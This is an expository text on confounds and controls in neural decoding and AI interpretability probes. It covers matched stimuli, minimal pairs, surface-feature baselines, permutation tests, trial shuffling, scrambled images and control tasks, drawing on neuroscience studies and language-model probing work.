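Animals tend to differ from tools and vehicles in outline and texture as well as in being alive. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that an image-recognition network could classify images accurately by using shape rather than category, since the two are often confounded in natural images. Brain regions that respond differently to animals and objects could also be responding to shape.

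Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, addressed this doubt by matching animals and objects in shape. They chose four groups of similarly shaped things, each with two animals and two objects, and used four photographs of each, 64 in all. For example, they matched a snake with a rope and a ladybug with a computer mouse. All the photographs were gray, with equal brightness and contrast. To check the match, they asked a separate group of 18 people to find one picture among 15 copies of another, which takes longer when the two pictures look alike. Within a shape group, telling an animal from an object was about as hard as telling apart two animals or two objects.

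Seventeen people then viewed the photographs in a brain scanner. Proklova and colleagues had already used unmatched pictures to locate the regions that respond more strongly to animals or to objects. All of these regions did so with the matched pictures too. Six of the eight pairs showed a reliable difference on their own, and the ladybug and computer mouse fell just short. The snail and bun showed no difference, perhaps because people often see snail shells without the animal.

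They also compared the patterns of activity that different pictures evoked. In each small part of the brain, they modeled the difference between two patterns as a weighted sum of two predictors: how different the pictures looked, as measured by the search times, and whether they belonged to different categories. Visual difference had an effect in about 52,000 cubic millimeters of cortex. Category had an effect of its own in about 7,900 cubic millimeters, which partly overlapped with the area where visual difference had an effect.

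This is good evidence that outline and texture do not fully explain the distinction between animals and objects in these regions. But visual difference affected a far larger area, so appearance could account for much of the difference found in an ordinary comparison between animals and objects.

A decoder can separate matched categories even if the cells do not group inputs by category. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations in a Population of Monkey Inferotemporal Neurons* sorted pictures by the cells' responses, without using category labels, and found that most clusters mixed animals with objects. Linear discriminants still separated the two categories better than chance, even when visual similarity within each category was minimized. The paper's explanation is that four-limbed animals and faces each form a compact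 group, and a flat boundary can put both groups on the same side in a space with many dimensions. Successful decoding with a matched reference therefore supports the claim that the categories are separable, but it does not show that the cells represent "animal" as a single category.

### Objects that look like animals

Being an animal and looking like one are also different properties. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) separates them with nine sets of three pictures, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The cow-shaped mug matches the ordinary mug in function, size and material, and the cow in features such as eyes and limbs.

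A system that groups things by whether they are alive should treat the cow mug as similar to the mug, while one that groups them by appearance should treat it as similar to the cow. Bracci and colleagues made a table for each possibility, listing the predicted differences between all 27 pictures, and the two tables were almost uncorrelated (0.07). They compared both tables with people's similarity judgments, the last layer of two image-recognition networks, and brain activity in 16 people.

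| System | Correlation with the appearance prediction | Correlation with the alive-or-not prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19 network | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet network | −0.01 | 0.55 |

The visual cortex gave the opposite result to the networks. In the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, on the underside of the back of the brain, how a thing looked predicted activity patterns better than whether it was alive did, even when the task was to say whether a picture showed a living animal. Only the front part of the region also reliably reflected whether the thing was alive.

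A face or animal decoder can therefore make errors that ordinary test pictures do not reveal. A decoder trained on this cortex to separate cows from mugs would probably classify a cow mug as an animal, while one trained on either network would probably classify it as an object. Both could be highly accurate on ordinary animals and objects.

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, traced the disagreement to training. They retrained the last two layers of AlexNet with lookalike objects labeled either as animals or as objects. When the lookalikes were labeled as animals, the network's output correlated at 0.57 with the appearance prediction and 0.16 with the alternative. When they were labeled as objects, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.70. Neither training on ordinary animals and objects alone nor extra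 training on faces and bodies made the network group lookalikes with animals.

Duyck and colleagues suggest that people may learn to treat such objects as animals because they often encounter toys and ornaments meant to represent animals.

Another explanation was that these networks lack the brain's feedback connections. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* by recording electrical activity from the scalp. The first responses to lookalikes were very similar to those for animals, while signals of what the objects really were came later and were weaker. An effect this early is unlikely to depend on slow feedback.

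### Objects with and without an illusory face

Some objects, such as a piece of fruit with two dark spots above a crease, appear to have a face. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) paired 32 photographs of such objects with 32 photographs of the same kinds of object without a face, chosen to look as similar as possible. They also used 32 human faces. People rated how easily they could see a face in each image from 0 to 10, and the average ratings were 6.3 for the illusory faces, 0.7 for the matched objects and almost 10 for the human faces.

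Wardle and colleagues trained linear decoders on brain scans from 16 people and tested them on pictures left out of training. The decoders could distinguish human faces from objects in all four regions examined, two of which respond most strongly to faces, one to objects and one to scenes. They distinguished illusory faces from matched objects reliably above chance only in the two face regions. Comparing human faces with objects therefore gave little indication of which regions respond specifically to faces, because those pictures also differed in many other ways.

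The matched effect was small, however. The reported statistics imply an accuracy of about 52% in both face regions, 51% in the object region and 50% in the scene region. They imply about 66% in the main face region for distinguishing human faces from objects. A gap of one percentage point between the face regions and the object region is weak evidence that only the face regions distinguish illusory faces.

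The match was also imperfect. The illusory faces were slightly more similar to human faces than the matched objects were, as measured by a computer model that summarizes an image's layout. Some of this difference may be unavoidable, because an arrangement of spots that looks like a face has part of a face's layout.

In recordings of the brain's magnetic field from 22 people, decoding of illusory faces from matched objects peaked about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, at the same time as decoding of human faces from objects. By about 250 milliseconds, the activity for illusory faces had become similar to that for ordinary objects. A face decoder fitted to the earlier activity would therefore be more likely to misclassify objects with illusory faces as faces than one fitted to the later activity.

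### Removing a confound afterward

When matching is impossible, researchers often record responses to the inputs they have and remove the unwanted property statistically. In *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*, Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017) call this the more common approach, but argue for designing stimuli in which category and visual features are independent.

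A short calculation shows the advantage. Let c be the concept label and z the unwanted property, both scaled to have a variance of 1, with correlation ρ between them. Suppose that a cell's response is vc + bz. Regressing the response on z gives a slope of b + ρv, because z gets credit for part of the concept's effect. Subtracting the fitted values leaves

v(c − ρz)

and the covariance of this remainder with the label is (1 − ρ²)v. If the stimuli make c and z independent, the correction removes none of the concept's effect. With a correlation of 0.9, it removes 81%. A decoder that fails after such a correction may therefore have lost the concept along with the confound.

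The correction can also bias the accuracy. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) found that regressing out a confound from the whole dataset before cross-validation can push accuracy below chance. In the extreme case, the confound coincides with the label, and the correction makes the concept and reference averages identical over the whole dataset. If the data are then split into equal halves, and the concept average happens to be 1 spike above the reference average in the training half, it must be 1 spike below it in the test half. The decoder therefore learns a difference that is reversed in the test data, which pushes its accuracy below chance.

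Snoek and colleagues found that discarding examples until the confound is balanced can instead make accuracy too high, because the discarded examples tend to be the ones the decoder would have misclassified. They recommend estimating the regression separately for each split, using only the training data.

*Family lexicon* combines matching and removal. The experiment used the names of famous people and places, and names that each participant knew personally. The researchers could match the famous names for length in advance, but not the names of participants' relatives. For those, they estimated how name length affected brain activity in the training data and subtracted the predicted effect from both the training and test data.

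Researchers can also check whether a correction worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* predicted binge drinking from brain scans, with sex and recruitment site as confounds. It also tested how well the scans predicted each confound and how well each confound predicted drinking, then repeated these tests after regression and after two ways of rebalancing the data. If the scans no longer predict the site after a correction, or the site no longer predicts drinking, the site cannot explain any remaining success in predicting drinking from the scans.

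### Confounds that cancel in averages

Some confounds affect decoding but not the average response across participants. Suppose a brain region becomes more active the longer a task takes. One participant is slower at task A, and another is slower at task B by the same amount. Activity during A minus activity during B might be +2 in the first person and −2 in the second, for an average of zero. But a decoder fitted to each person separately can use the difference in both. If it is 70% accurate for each, the average accuracy is also 70%, even though the region may carry no information about the task itself.

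Michael Todd, Leigh Nystrom and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2013 that balancing a property across participants is enough when analyzing average responses, because opposite effects cancel, but not when decoding, because accuracy does not reflect an effect's direction. Evidence on how often response times matter in practice is mixed. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* cites work on both sides and describes a control in which the researchers removed the effect of response times within each participant and repeated the decoding.

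The same problem can arise with probes. Suppose a researcher trains one probe per topic and averages their accuracies. If the concept texts are longer than the reference texts in half of the topics and shorter in the other half, length is balanced overall, but each probe can still use it to tell the two sets apart.

### Properties that nobody matched

Researchers can match only the properties they have thought of. Proklova and colleagues acknowledge that their animals may have differed from the objects in features the search task did not detect, such as eyes, which become important only once a viewer recognizes the animal.

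A category can combine several properties. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* lists being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency and being unpredictable. A snake and a rope of the same shape differ in all five, though only partly in looking like an animal. An experiment with such pairs can therefore show that something other than shape matters, but not which of these properties matters.

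Later research sometimes finds a property that earlier studies had missed. In brain scans, some animals had evoked more animal-like activity than others, which suggested a continuum of animacy. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* attributes these differences to how closely an animal resembles human faces and bodies, rather than to its place in a biological hierarchy. Matching the outlines of animals and objects would not have separated these two explanations.

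### Minimal pairs and hard negatives for probes

Researchers can match text more closely than photographs because they can change one word and leave the rest alone. A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the words needed to add or remove the concept. For apology, the pair might be "The clerk apologized for the delay" and "The clerk explained the delay".

The difference of means over such pairs is the average of the differences within them. If activity along some direction has variance σ² in each set and a correlation of r within pairs, the variance of the estimate from N pairs is

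2σ²(1 − r)/N

With a within-pair correlation of r = 0.9, 25 minimal pairs give as precise an estimate as 250 concept texts and 250 unrelated non-concept texts. The added precision applies only to the direction for pairs of this kind. If every pair replaces "apologized" with "explained", the direction may represent those verbs more than apology in general.

Hard negatives are non-concept inputs that closely resemble concept inputs. Unlike members of minimal pairs, they need not match a particular concept input. They are useful in both training and testing.

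Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, used minimal pairs for training and hard negatives for testing. For each of ten concepts, an AI agent wrote 25 minimal-pair sentences and used them to compute a difference of means in the language model Gemma 2. For the concept of references to JSON, a format for storing data, the random negatives were unrelated texts, and the hard negatives included code that handled data structures without mentioning JSON.

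They compared this probe with two other methods. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Method | Random and hard negatives | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means from minimal pairs | 0.892 | 0.856 |
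| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The probe and the oracle perform almost equally well when hard and random negatives are pooled, but they differ much more on hard negatives alone. Only 48 of the 408 negatives were hard, so the pooled result mostly reflects performance on random ones. Against random negatives alone, the figures imply an AUC of about 0.90 for the probe and 0.89 for the oracle.

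Each concept had only two to eight hard negatives, so the results for them are less certain than three decimal places suggest. The comparison also does not show that minimal pairs improved the probe. Showing this would require fitting the same kind of probe to random negatives and testing it on the same texts.

### Antonyms and texts without the concept

An antonym may be a poorer match than it seems, even though it keeps the topic and reverses the concept. Texts about kindness and cruelty both concern how people treat one another, which a neutral text about the weather does not.

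Suppose neutral text has average activity 0, moral relevance adds a vector t, and kindness adds a vector v while cruelty subtracts it. The average is t + v for kind texts and t − v for cruel ones. Subtracting the neutral average from the kind average gives the direction t + v, and subtracting the cruel average from the kind average gives 2v. If t and v are perpendicular and equally long, these two directions are 45 degrees apart.

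The second probe also handles neutral text badly, because it measures only whether a text is closer to kind or cruel and can't identify texts that are neither. Its threshold lies halfway between kind and cruel texts, which is where the average neutral text scores. If the scores of neutral texts are spread evenly around that average, the probe labels half of them as kind.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* reports a human check of its non-concept texts, which revealed that some were about the concept's opposite. Thirty-one people gave 540 usable ratings of 180 pairs of texts. For 14 of the 17 concepts, at least 76% of ratings confirmed that the non-concept text lacked the concept. The figure was about 63% for causation and deception and 45% for moral valence, where none of the ten rated pairs reached the required agreement. The supposedly neutral texts for moral valence were mostly about morally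 bad things.

The probe's accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because antonyms are easy to separate. Stability could not have revealed it either, because the directions for these three concepts were as stable as the others. Each direction was a good estimate of the contrast between a concept and its opposite, but its name suggested that it measured whether the concept was present.

### Text matched in format

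Non-concept texts may also differ from concept texts in format. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. If the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the reference prompts are ordinary user requests, the probe may detect the multiple-choice format instead.

One way to match the format is to hold it constant, for example by making every prompt multiple-choice. The other is to balance it, so that half of each set is multiple-choice and half is not. These two methods can give very different probes. Suppose that a test prompt raises the activity of unit 1 by 2, and the multiple-choice format raises the activity of both units by 3. The average activities are then as follows.

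| Prompt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test, multiple-choice | 5 | 3 |
| Ordinary request, multiple-choice | 3 | 3 |
| Test, free-form | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary request, free-form | 0 | 0 |

With only multiple-choice prompts, the difference of means is (2, 0), and the threshold on unit 1 is 4. The probe separates the training prompts but misses typical free-form tests, which score 2 on unit 1. The multiple-choice format can't help separate the training prompts because they all share it, but training only on that format still makes the probe fail on plain inputs.

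Balancing the format lets a linear discriminant correct for it. If each unit also has independent noise with variance 0.25, the discriminant points along (1, −0.9). Projecting onto this direction removes most of the format's effect, and a threshold of 1.15 classifies all four averages correctly. The difference of means is still (2, 0) and cannot make this correction. Its threshold on unit 1 moves to 2.5, so it still misses typical free-form tests and now also flags typical multiple-choice requests.

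A researcher can also use a balanced set to test whether the format matters, by computing a separate error rate for each of the four kinds of prompt.

### Comparing a probe with surface features

If researchers cannot match every obvious property, they can measure how well those properties alone predict the label. The decoder then has to beat this surface-feature baseline instead of chance.

In neuroscience, *Using neural distance to predict reaction time for categorizing the animacy, shape, and abstract properties of objects* tested a classifier that was given only a summary of each image's layout. On new images, the classifier was 88% accurate at identifying the type of shape, but only 38% accurate at identifying whether the image showed something animate. Layout could therefore explain successful decoding of shape, but it was a poor explanation for that of animacy.

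Balp-Straffon and colleagues used such a baseline for their probes of whether a model would follow the developer or the user. Their prompts covered 41 kinds of conflict, such as a developer asking for JSON and a user asking for plain prose, with several styles of wording. The baseline was a logistic regression that received only the kind of conflict, the two wording styles, and which instruction came from the developer. It predicted the model's choice with 80% accuracy on data where the two outcomes were equally common, mainly because the model was much more likely to follow the developer in some kinds of conflict than in others.

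In Llama-3.1-8B, all three probes looked successful compared with chance, but the difference of means beat the baseline by only 1 percentage point, while the logistic probe beat it by 12 and the linear discriminant by 17. The linear discriminant beat the baseline by 20 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 16 in gpt-oss-20b. A control with shuffled labels gave about 50%, so it could not have shown how much the surface features explained.

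The baseline may still be too weak. It has one weight for each kind of conflict and a single weight for which instruction came from the developer, so it cannot learn that the effect of which instruction came from the developer depends on the kind of conflict. Suppose a model always writes prose rather than JSON, and always uses bulleted rather than numbered lists. Whether it follows the developer then depends entirely on which instruction the developer gave. But if the data code "developer asks for JSON" and "developer asks for bullets" with the same value, the model disobeys the developer at that value in the first conflict and obeys in the second. The baseline would do no better than guessing on these two conflicts, although surface features determine every outcome.

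A baseline that could learn a separate rate for every combination of conflict and instruction would be harder to beat. The researchers could also fit and test a probe within a single combination, such as prompts where the developer always asks for JSON and the user always asks for prose. Then neither the kind of conflict nor the source of each instruction could explain the probe's accuracy.

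## Shuffled labels, trials and stimuli

Balp-Straffon and colleagues could not detect the influence of surface features by shuffling labels, because a shuffled control tests only for the structure it destroys. Researchers use "shuffling" to mean three procedures, each of which destroys different structure.

| Procedure | What it destroys | What it keeps | Hypothesis it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
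| Shuffling labels across trials | Any link between activity and category | All the activity, including correlations between cells | Activity is unrelated to category |
| Shuffling trials within a condition, separately for each cell | Correlations between the cells' fluctuations | Each cell's responses to each condition | Correlated fluctuations make no difference to decoding |
| Scrambling the stimuli | The arrangement that makes a picture recognizable | Chosen image statistics, such as contrast at each scale | The remaining statistics explain the result |

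### The permutation test

Suppose an experimenter has 50 face trials and 50 house trials, and a cross-validated decoder classifies 91 of the 100 correctly. A permutation test estimates how often a decoder would do this well if activity were unrelated to category.

1. Fit and test the decoder with the real labels, and record its accuracy.
2. Deal the 50 "face" and 50 "house" labels out to the trials at random, leaving the activity as it was.
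3. Repeat the whole analysis with these labels, and record the accuracy.
4. Do this B times, and count the number of shuffles, k, that reach at least the real accuracy.
5. Calculate p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which applies statistical lessons from brain imaging to AI models, explains that the added 1s ensure that p is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time when activity and category are unrelated. This holds for any B, but the smallest possible p depends on B. It is about 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

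Step 3 has to include every choice that used the labels. If the experimenter first picked the cells that best distinguished faces from houses and shuffled the labels only afterward, those cells would carry chance differences that favor the real labels, and p would be too small.

The test is also misleading if it shuffles labels trial by trial when stimuli repeat. If each photograph appears 15 times, a decoder can succeed by recognizing individual photographs. Shuffling single trials gives different labels to showings of the same photograph, so the shuffled decoders can't succeed this way, but the real one still can. Shuffling labels by photograph, so that all 15 showings share one label, fixes this.

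*Refit the Probe* (2026) takes this precaution with probes that track a changing quantity through a sequence, such as whether a count is odd or even. It moves each sequence's entire list of labels to another sequence, so the labels depend on position as before. On the odd-or-even task, control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, and the real probes reached at least 99.97%. On a task with nested brackets, where guessing from position alone gives 24.2%, the controls stayed between 24.1% and 24.4%.

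### What a passed test leaves open

Shuffling the labels turns both classes into random mixtures of faces and houses. The difference of means between them is zero on average, and for a single cell its standard deviation is

s × √(1/n_C + 1/n_R)

where s is the standard deviation of the cell's count over all trials, and n_C and n_R are the numbers of concept and reference trials. If s is 4 for cell C, which responds to straight edges, chance gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8. The real gap between faces and houses is 7. A decoder that reads only straight edges would therefore pass easily.

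The test cannot show whether the decoder would classify an apple as a face, because neither the real data nor the shuffles include an apple. In the two-cell example, the decoders fitted to references A and B were both 87.6% accurate. With 200 test inputs, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so both decoders would pass by more than ten standard deviations. Yet their axes are 72 degrees apart, and each decoder flags half of the other's reference inputs.

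Decoders can pass a label permutation test on images in which people mostly recognize nothing. *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition* used brain scans to decode the original category of scrambled images, which kept only low-level features of the pictures they came from. The decoding passed the test in nearly every cortical region examined, with p = 0.001 in both early visual cortex and the ventral temporal cortex. The analysis included the few trials on which people reported recognizing something, but these are unlikely to explain success in so many regions.

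A more demanding shuffle keeps a suspected confound in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies this control to its probes of recovering and failed states. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes' AUC exceeded that of the control probes by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis. Position alone therefore does not explain the probes' success. The equivalent control for Balp-Straffon and colleagues would shuffle labels only among prompts with the same kind of conflict, wording and source of each instruction.

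### Permutation tests for angles

Researchers can apply the same test to the angle between two axes. In *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025) recorded from four brain regions while pairs of macaques looked at each other freely. In each region they computed one axis separating looks at the partner's face from looks at an object, and another separating periods of high and low social engagement. The angles were 85 degrees in the amygdala (p = 0.11) and 88 in the anterior cingulate gyrus (p = 0.71), but 69 in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.006) and 78 in the orbitofrontal cortex (p = 0.025).

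Qi and colleagues conclude that the two axes are perpendicular in the amygdala and cingulate gyrus. However, their test only found no reliable departure from perpendicular in those regions, which could also happen with too little data. The evidence that the axes overlap in the other two regions is firmer, because the p values there are small.

Testing a reference shift needs a different shuffle. The researcher would pool reference sets A and B, split the inputs at random into two new sets of the original sizes, fit a decoder for the same concept set against each, and record the angle between the two axes. Repeating this many times gives the range of angles expected if A and B were samples from one population. In the two-cell example with plenty of data, both new sets would be equal mixtures of A and B, so both axes would point close to (1, 0) and the angles would be near zero, compared with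 the real 72 degrees. With few inputs, the shuffled angles would be larger, and would show how much of the real angle could be due to sampling.

### Trial shuffling and the discriminant

In trial shuffling, the experimenter keeps the labels and, separately for each cell, shuffles the order of the trials on which the animal saw the same stimulus. A row of shuffled data might then combine cell A's count from trial 3 with cell B's count from trial 17. Each cell keeps its average and variance for each stimulus, but the cells no longer rise and fall together from trial to trial.

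The difference of means therefore stays exactly the same. The covariance matrix S loses its off-diagonal entries, apart from chance, and the linear discriminant gives cell i the weight

(average for the concept − average for the reference)/(variance of cell i)

Suppose that the concept, A and B in the two-cell example are each a single stimulus shown many times. Shuffling the trials doesn't change the direction of the discriminant against A, which stays at (1, 1), but it turns the discriminant against B by 27 degrees, from (2, −1) to (1, 0). The angle between the two falls from 72 degrees to 45, so they would differ by 45 degrees even if the cells fluctuated independently.

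*Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, 2006) discusses whether general principles determine when correlations add or remove information. In the two-cell example, whether they add or remove it depends on what the correlated responses are compared with. A decoder fitted to shuffled trials does not account for correlations, and the experimenter can test it on shuffled or real trials.

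| Reference | Fitted and tested on real trials | Fitted on shuffled, tested on real trials | Fitted and tested on shuffled trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.1% |
| B | 87.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Both rows use the same two cells, with a correlation of 0.5. Both cells respond more to the concept than to A, so fluctuations that raise both look like the concept, and removing the correlation improves decoding. When the concept is compared with B, the second cell is useful only for canceling the first cell's noise, so removing the correlation makes decoding worse.

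The table also shows that removing correlations and ignoring them have different effects. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* makes this distinction with the same comparisons. Against A, removing the correlation adds 4.5 points, but a decoder that ignores it loses nothing. *Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Population Codes, Revisited* therefore describes the change in information caused by shuffling as a confounded measure of whether correlations matter for decoding.

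In recordings from the part of the rat cortex that processes whisker movements, the effect of shuffling trials depended on the decoder. In *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex*, shuffling improved a decoder that added up all the cells' spikes by an average of 44% on the study's performance measure. It had no systematic effect on the best linear decoder, whose weights could already cancel some of the shared fluctuations. *High Stimulus-Related Information in Barrel Cortex Inhibitory Interneurons* reported small gains from shuffling for linear discriminants using all the recorded cells, from 2.1% at low stimulation rates to 5.4% at ten stimuli per second. The axis can turn considerably even when accuracy changes little, as it did against B, where it turned 27 degrees while accuracy changed by 3.5 points.

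Shuffling also supports Ni and colleagues' explanation of why decoders fitted to one orientation change differ from those fitted to many. When they shuffled the trials of their simulated V4 cells, which removed the correlations between cells, the relationship between performance and the original correlations became almost the same for both kinds of decoder.

These results depend on shuffling only among showings of the same picture. Shuffling across different faces would also destroy correlations that arise because two cells respond to the same facial feature. An AI model's activations normally have no trial-to-trial fluctuations to shuffle. A researcher can still shuffle each unit's activations across the texts of one class, but this removes all the covariance within the class, including the part that reflects differences in content.

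### Scrambled pictures and category patterns

An experimenter can compare scrambled faces with scrambled houses to test whether the statistics that scrambling preserves are enough to separate the categories. The experimenter can also compare intact faces with scrambled faces, using the scrambled faces as a new reference set that matches the intact ones in those statistics.

Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, made the comparison using scrambled pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations. Global scrambling keeps the strength of each pattern but shifts its position at random. Local scrambling does this separately within each square of an 8-by-8 grid, so the object's rough outline survives. In a separate test, people named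 98.4% of the intact pictures, 6.9% of the locally scrambled ones and 0.8% of the globally scrambled ones.

Twenty-two other people saw the pictures in a scanner, with the scrambled versions first so that they would not know what to look for. All five categories had distinct activity patterns when the pictures were intact or locally scrambled, but only bottles did when the pictures were globally scrambled. Coggan and colleagues then tabulated how similar the patterns were within and between categories for each version of the pictures. The table for intact pictures correlated at 0.88 with the one for local scrambling and at 0.53 with the one for global scrambling.

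The correlation of 0.88 somewhat overstates the agreement. Each table has only 15 values, and five of them compare a category with itself, so part of the correlation arises because the patterns repeat from person to person. Coggan and colleagues also subtracted each voxel's average over the five categories, which Garrido and colleagues showed can make one category look distinct because another one is. Correlating the patterns for intact pictures directly with those for locally scrambled ones gave nearly the same table (0.93), which is better evidence. Even so, the scrambled pictures did not account for all the variation that could be explained given the noise.

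A decoder gives a more direct test, because an experimenter can train it on intact pictures and test it on scrambled ones. Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, did this and the reverse, using EEG responses to bottles, faces and houses. When the decoder was trained on intact pictures and tested on locally scrambled ones, or the reverse, its accuracy was above chance for 40% of the 400 milliseconds that the picture was visible and for 49% of the next 400. With global scrambling, the figures were 4% and 0%. Category patterns appeared about 80–100 milliseconds after onset for all three kinds of picture, but lasted until about 800 milliseconds for intact pictures, 400–500 for locally scrambled ones and 300 for globally scrambled ones. An axis fitted early in the response is therefore more likely to depend on image statistics than one fitted late.

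Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, used "texforms", synthetic images that preserve some of an object's texture and form but that people cannot recognize. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes them as lacking clear contours and three-dimensional shape. Texforms of large and small animals and objects still produced the large-scale map of animacy and size along the entire ventral pathway, which shows that mid-level features are sufficient to produce it. This is compatible with Proklova and colleagues' finding of a category effect after matching shape, which suggests that the features they measured were not the whole explanation.

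### Scrambled pictures as the reference set

Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned four young macaques repeatedly, some from the first weeks of life to more than two years old. They compared the animals' responses to monkey faces, scrambled monkey faces and box-shaped objects chosen to look as unlike faces as possible. By about 200 days, the face patches responded most to faces, less to scrambled faces and least to objects. Part of the usual difference between responses to faces and objects may therefore come from local shapes and colors, which scrambled faces share with intact ones.

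In the youngest monkeys, aged 30 to 48 days, whether the future face patches appeared selective for faces depended on the comparison. They responded reliably more to films of monkeys' faces than to films of scenery, but not reliably more than to the same films with the faces pixelated (p = 0.15). With only 12 measurements, the test could have missed a small preference for faces, but two older monkeys showed a clear one.

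Whether the decoding axis would change direction depends on whether the average activity for scrambled faces lies on the line between the averages for objects and faces. An intermediate response averaged over a whole region is not enough to tell.

Scrambling a picture also changes how strongly early visual areas respond to it. In *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017) found that V1, V2 and V3 all responded more to scrambled pictures than to intact ones. A decoder could therefore separate faces from scrambled faces there by the overall level of activity. It is also impossible to match everything except the object's identity. In *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*, people performed at chance when identifying synthetic textures that matched intact objects on every feature of a detailed texture model. The paper infers that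 vision uses features the model omits, and a decoder that separates intact from scrambled pictures can use them too.

The counterpart for language models is text with its words in random order. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary and length but destroys the grammar. If a probe still separates shuffled apologies from shuffled non-apologies, words such as "apologized" may be enough. A probe for who apologized to whom could not separate "The clerk apologized to the customer" from "The customer apologized to the clerk" after shuffling, because the two sentences contain the same words. Shuffled text has the same weakness as scrambled pictures when used as a reference set, because a probe trained to separate normal apologies from shuffled ones can succeed by detecting broken grammar. It may then flag any well-formed sentence.

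### Control tasks with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known shuffled control for probes. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used it for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag.

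A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could have memorized much of the task. Shuffling the tags separately for every occurrence would not have revealed this, because the network would have had nothing consistent to memorize.

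Later work questioned both the control task and its interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, which makes the control task easier and less like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy fell substantially. It should have stayed the same if it measured only the probe's capacity to memorize. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is present.

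Control tasks are still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong for concept probes. Random labels are unrelated to anything that accompanies the concept, so a probe that reads straight edges instead of faces would also be highly selective. Selectivity also differs from specificity, which measures false alarms.

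Many concept probes use each text only once, which makes a control task uninformative. A probe trained on random labels then can't predict the random labels of the test texts better than chance, so control accuracy is about 50% and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points. A researcher could get a useful control by assigning random labels to something the texts share, such as their topic or template.

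### Random vectors

A concept activation vector can have a random baseline too, in which a second set of random pictures replaces the concept pictures. If the two sets have n and N pictures from one population with covariance S_R, the difference of means averages zero and has covariance

(1/n + 1/N) S_R

These random vectors therefore tend to point along the directions in which ordinary pictures vary most. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector and turns a TCAV score of 0.9 into 0.1, so the random scores are symmetric around 0.5, but they can be far from it. If a small push along a given vector has much the same effect on all zebra photographs, nearly every random vector will have a score close to 0 or 1.

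This matters for the significance test of Kim and colleagues, who keep one concept set and change the random set up to 500 times. Suppose the "concept" set is also a random sample, equal in size to the others but kept fixed. Its average differs from the population average by chance, and all 500 vectors share that offset. If activity is Gaussian, half of all such samples would give a photograph's sensitivity the same sign in at least 75% of the repetitions. With 500 repetitions, a test against 0.5 would often be significant. A fairer test compares the concept's average score with the averages from many random sets, each used in turn as the concept. Even then, a concept can pass because its pictures differ in background or lighting from the single population that supplies all the random sets.

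### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random ones. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction.

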